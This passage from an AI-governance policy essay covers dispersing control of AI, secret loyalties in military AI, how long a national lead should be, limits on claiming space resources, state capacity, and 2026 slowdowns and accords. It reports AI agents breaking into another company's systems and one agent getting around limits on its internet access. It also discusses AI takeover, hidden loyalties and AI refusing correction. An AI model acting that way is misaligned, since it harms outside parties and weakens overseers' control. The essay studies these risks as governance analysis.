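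The United States agreed to renegotiate because it cared most about the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to build, and because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. A country leading in AGI might expect its lead to grow, so it would have less reason to promise renegotiation and much less reason to keep that promise. The United States also needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and ground stations. As Forethought points out, it depends on its allies even more for AI, since Taiwan makes the best chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that produce them. That dependence could end once the United States had enough chips or could make its own, so its allies should settle the terms of renegotiation before then.

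The terms should also specify what happens if the talks fail. Intelsat's interim agreements lasted eight and a half years, and American negotiators had wanted them to last as long as possible. An AGI project could remove the dominant member's incentive to prolong interim terms by cancelling that member's extra votes on a fixed date, whether or not a new agreement was ready.

### Dispersed control

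Dispersing control of AI protects mainly against a coup by the people who command it. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, sharing oversight among several branches of government, and limiting even senior executives' access to the strongest systems.

Suppose three companies each supply a third of an army's AI, and each has an independent 5% chance of building a secret loyalty into it. If a coup needs two thirds of the army, the risk is about 0.7%, compared with 5% if one company supplied everything. But if a third of the army would be enough, the risk rises to about 14%, because plotters have three chances to succeed. Using several suppliers is safer only if no single supplier's systems could seize power and the systems are really separate. Three companies that adapted the same model might share the same hidden loyalty.

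Oversight has a similar weakness, because inspectors may depend on the people they inspect. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that one team monitor risks and another manage them, and that the project prepare a response to an internal power grab. Such a plan would achieve little if only the project's leaders could activate it. Courts and legislators would need their own access to the project's records, and AI capable of analyzing those records.

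Another safeguard is to build AI that obeys the law rather than whoever is giving orders. Winter and Bullock suggest testing how reliably a system refuses illegal orders, then banning officials from using systems that do badly. This could restore part of the check that soldiers and civil servants provide when they refuse to take part in a coup.

This safeguard would not stop a leader who could change the law first. A president with a compliant legislature might pass an emergency act that made each step legal, and the AI would then carry out those steps. The safeguard also fails if one person can retrain the system, so changes to the system should need approval from more than one institution. A system that sometimes misjudges the law might also refuse a legitimate order during a war.

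Suppliers can refuse too, but governments can punish them for it. Winter and Bullock say the US Department of War appeared to misuse emergency powers against Anthropic over its position in a contract negotiation. They accept that a government might need such powers in a real emergency, but they don't propose expanding them, because a government could abuse them to concentrate power.

Multilateral projects spread control across countries. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill argues that most of the benefit would come from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* recommends a coalition of democracies under an explicitly temporary agreement, in case the first AGI project turns into a world government. A coalition is slower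 to set up than a national project, has more people who could leak its secrets, and might alarm the countries it leaves out. A member that hosts all the computers could also expel the others.

### A safe lead or a dangerous one?

A project that is well ahead of its rivals can afford to slow down and test its systems, but the same lead gives its leaders exclusive access to powerful AI. Suppose that without a lead the risk of AI takeover is 10%, and that every six months of lead halve it. Suppose also that each month of lead adds half a percentage point to the risk of a permanent human dictatorship, or a quarter of a point if there are strong checks on the project's leaders. Treating the two outcomes as mutually exclusive and equally bad gives these totals:

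| Lead | AI takeover | Total risk, weak checks | Total risk, strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 months | 5% | 8% | 6.5% |
| 12 months | 2.5% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 24 months | 0.6% | 12.6% | 6.6% |

With weak checks on a project's leaders, the safest lead is about seven months, and a two-year lead is worse than none. Strong checks raise the safest lead to about 13 months. These figures are based on invented rates, but they show why safeguards on a project's leaders should come before efforts to lengthen its lead. Export controls and better protection against theft could lengthen the United States' lead without restraining whoever holds it.

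Rivals might also agree to let one country lead. MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay that China might accept this if the United States credibly promised to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. He thinks the United States should prefer a guaranteed 80% of a very large gain to an 80% chance of all of it. The expected gain is the same, but the guaranteed share removes the risk of getting nothing. But China would need some way to enforce the promise after the United States had become strong enough to break it.

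### Space

Limits on claiming space resources are meant to stop a country or company from using the solar system's energy to outgrow everyone else, and to stop whoever reaches other stars first from keeping them forever.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty or "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. But it doesn't clearly say whether a company may own what it extracts. If it may, a company could extract everything valuable in an asteroid without owning the asteroid. The treaty also doesn't clearly say whether filling the best orbits around the Sun with solar collectors would count as appropriation.

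National laws have begun to settle the question in the companies' favour. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens own, use and sell the resources they recover, and states that the United States does not thereby claim sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation.

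These rules matter little while companies are extracting hardly anything, so governments could still change them easily. Forethought suggests adding a clause to new space laws and treaties requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. An alternative would allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. MacAskill thinks a clause like this might meet little opposition now, because few of the people involved expect anyone to need it for decades.

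He also suggests limits that would apply only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had reached 1% of Earth's. Conditional limits avoid holding back today's space industry, but they have to take effect early enough. A space economy at 1% of Earth's present economy would take nearly seven years to equal it if it doubled every year, but less than seven months if it doubled every month. In the faster case, the strongest country might refuse to stop. Governments should therefore agree on the rules, and on how to enforce them, well before the condition is met.

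The limits would mean giving up more as technology advanced. Permanently giving up most of the Sun's energy would be an enormous loss, so the limits should expire too. They could also fail, because the Outer Space Treaty lets any country withdraw with a year's notice, and a first mover might not give notice.

### Building capacity without restricting development

A government can also prepare to act without restricting anyone yet. Winter and Bullock call this preparation "radical" because they think governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on it. They assume there is a real possibility that AI will transform society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Given that possibility, they say, even a policy with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth many times what governments put into it.

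This argument would justify too many projects. A great many have a 5% chance of helping, and a government can't fund them all without limit. Strict priority creates the same problem for budgets. Political capital is even scarcer than money. But most of their actual proposals are cheap enough not to need such a strong argument. They calculate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each email the government once every few months.

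Other proposals would make rules easier to correct. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define which models a law covers, because a regulator can update a definition faster than a legislature can pass a new law. They would also protect whistleblowers who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. California's current law covers such reports only from staff whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks.

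They apply the same reasoning to laws that prevent regulation, which can become entrenched simply because passing new laws is hard. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on American states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would probably have struggled to reverse the ban or replace it with national rules.

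Winter and Bullock discuss the objections that officials may use new powers too readily and that regulators answer to voters less directly than legislators do. They reply that elected politicians can supervise the regulators. The writer Dean Ball argues that private bodies should do at least as much of the governing as governments. Winter and Bullock respond that private schemes, including Ball's, still need a competent public office to license the private bodies.

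A more serious objection is that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this danger but think it is small for measures such as safety testing, which give officials little power over citizens. That seems right for testing, but the danger depends on who gets the results. If companies report only to the president's staff, those staff will know what the strongest systems can do while the legislature and courts do not. Also sending the reports to a legislative committee would keep most of the benefit and reduce the danger.

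Capacity also helps only if someone uses it. An expert agency could see a company becoming too powerful and still lack the legal authority or political support to intervene.

### What the 2026 slowdowns did about entrenchment

Slowing AI development gives every other safeguard more time to work. AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, mostly because of accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's September account, *Path to Astra*, says the company paused some training for two weeks afterwards and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI paused again after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters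 reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model.

These pauses may have made an AI takeover less likely, but they did not address who controls the AI. Withholding a model from the public can even make access more exclusive if the company's staff keep using it. OpenAI's September pause partly avoided this because it also stopped the company's most capable models from using tools.

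Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader proposal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Evaluators working inside AI companies could do the most to prevent entrenchment. They could check who uses a company's strongest systems and whether anyone can train a model in secret, but only if their terms let them investigate executives and report to someone outside. Coordinating the industry's pace is less clearly helpful. If the leading companies agree on how fast everyone may go, they may slow a dangerous race but also preserve their own positions.

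On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration preferred this to regulation, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

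The companies set deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they will form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They will adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and that the controls will cover cyber and biological security.

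One stated purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A model that helped an executive seize power might still satisfy them, because it would be doing what its user expected. Auditors could do much more about entrenchment if they also looked for hidden loyalties and checked who can change a model's instructions. A board committee might catch an executive acting alone, but it would be a weak check on a plan that the board supported. The government itself seems to want a stronger lead for the United States. The federal unit that Trump announced in October is meant to keep the country ahead of the world, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

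The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

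After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not take major military action on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

A rule requiring human involvement is useful against accidents and AI takeover, but it wouldn't prevent a coup, because an army of robots that obeyed one person would satisfy it. To do that, the rule would have to require several people from different institutions, each able to refuse. Even a promise to keep one person involved would be hard to verify, because a rival can't easily tell whether an officer considered a decision or just approved whatever the AI recommended.

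The two governments remain far from an agreement on pace. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days earlier, the United States had tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, a move China opposed (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). MacAskill's Forethought essay suggests measures that would be easier to check than a promise about software. For example, each country could cap the number of power stations or chips it adds each year, as long as the other did the same. That would slow industrial growth, but it might do little to stop rapid software progress on existing chips.

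### Preventing lock-in or improving it

All these measures are meant to prevent irreversible outcomes. Steering is meant to make such an outcome better if it happens anyway, by giving AI better values, designing fairer institutions or planning a better division of resources.

The choice between preventing lock-in and steering it toward a better outcome depends partly on how likely lock-in is. Suppose an open future is worth 80 points and a locked-in one 40. Cutting the chance of lock-in by five percentage points adds 2 points, whatever the initial chance. Making the locked-in future 4 points better adds 0.8 points if lock-in has a 20% chance, 2 points if it has a 50% chance and 3.6 points if it has a 90% chance. Someone who thinks lock-in is nearly inevitable should therefore put more effort into steering, even if they would much prefer to prevent it.

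MacAskill's main example in his Forethought essay is AI that wants to do good. Such AI could give leaders better advice, much as a president does better with honest advisers than with cronies. If it took over despite efforts to prevent this, it might at least leave people a flourishing society on Earth. He thinks it is safer to give AI a good way of working out what is right than a fixed list of values, because an AI with a flawed method might correct it, while one with flawed values would tend to preserve them.

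He doubts that companies will do this, since they want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial. Doing so also conflicts with safety. AI that accepts correction from its operators is less likely to take over, but more useful to operators planning a coup. AI with strong principles of its own might refuse to help them, but it might also refuse correction when its principles are wrong.

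Better voting methods are less risky to try. Most democracies let each voter name a single candidate, but researchers have developed methods that represent voters' opinions better. Countries rarely switch, because a new method changes who holds power. If new institutions for governing AGI copy the usual method, they may be stuck with it, so alternatives would be worth testing before anyone has an interest in keeping the usual one.

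Preventing disasters that fall short of extinction could help with both prevention and steering. MacAskill worries that a nuclear war or pandemic could destroy today's democracies and leave the survivors less trusting and cooperative. Any lock-in that followed would be more likely to be bad.

### How the mix changes

Expected value, weighted priority and lexical priority would all support some of these measures but differ on the rest. In the invented figures below, the change in expected value already includes the ordinary harm of lock-in. Weighted priority also applies the earlier 100-point penalty for a *bad* lock-in, so it adds one point for each percentage point by which a measure cuts that risk.

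| Measure | Expected value | Risk of bad lock-in | Expected value alone | Weighted priority | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train officials and require reports | +0.5 | −0.5 points | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Make AGI and space agreements temporary | +0.5 | −1 point | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Agree on a six-month slowdown | −1 | −2 points | Reject | Adopt | Adopt |
| Halt AGI indefinitely under strict inspection | −30 | −3 points | Reject | Reject | Adopt |
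| Improve a settlement that is already acceptable | +2 | +0.1 points | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |

If governments maximized expected value, they would build capacity, make early commitments that required little sacrifice, and steer development a good deal. They would slow development only when the benefits of extra time outweighed the harms of delay. Weighted priority would add longer slowdowns, more duplication among suppliers and stricter limits on space, at least until the sacrifice became too large.

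Lexical priority would change the strategy much more. It would justify steering only where it turned a bad lock-in into an acceptable one, and would rule out any further improvement that raised the risk of a bad lock-in even slightly. It would also require the indefinite halt, unless the chance of the halt itself becoming a bad lock-in was large enough to cancel the three-point reduction.
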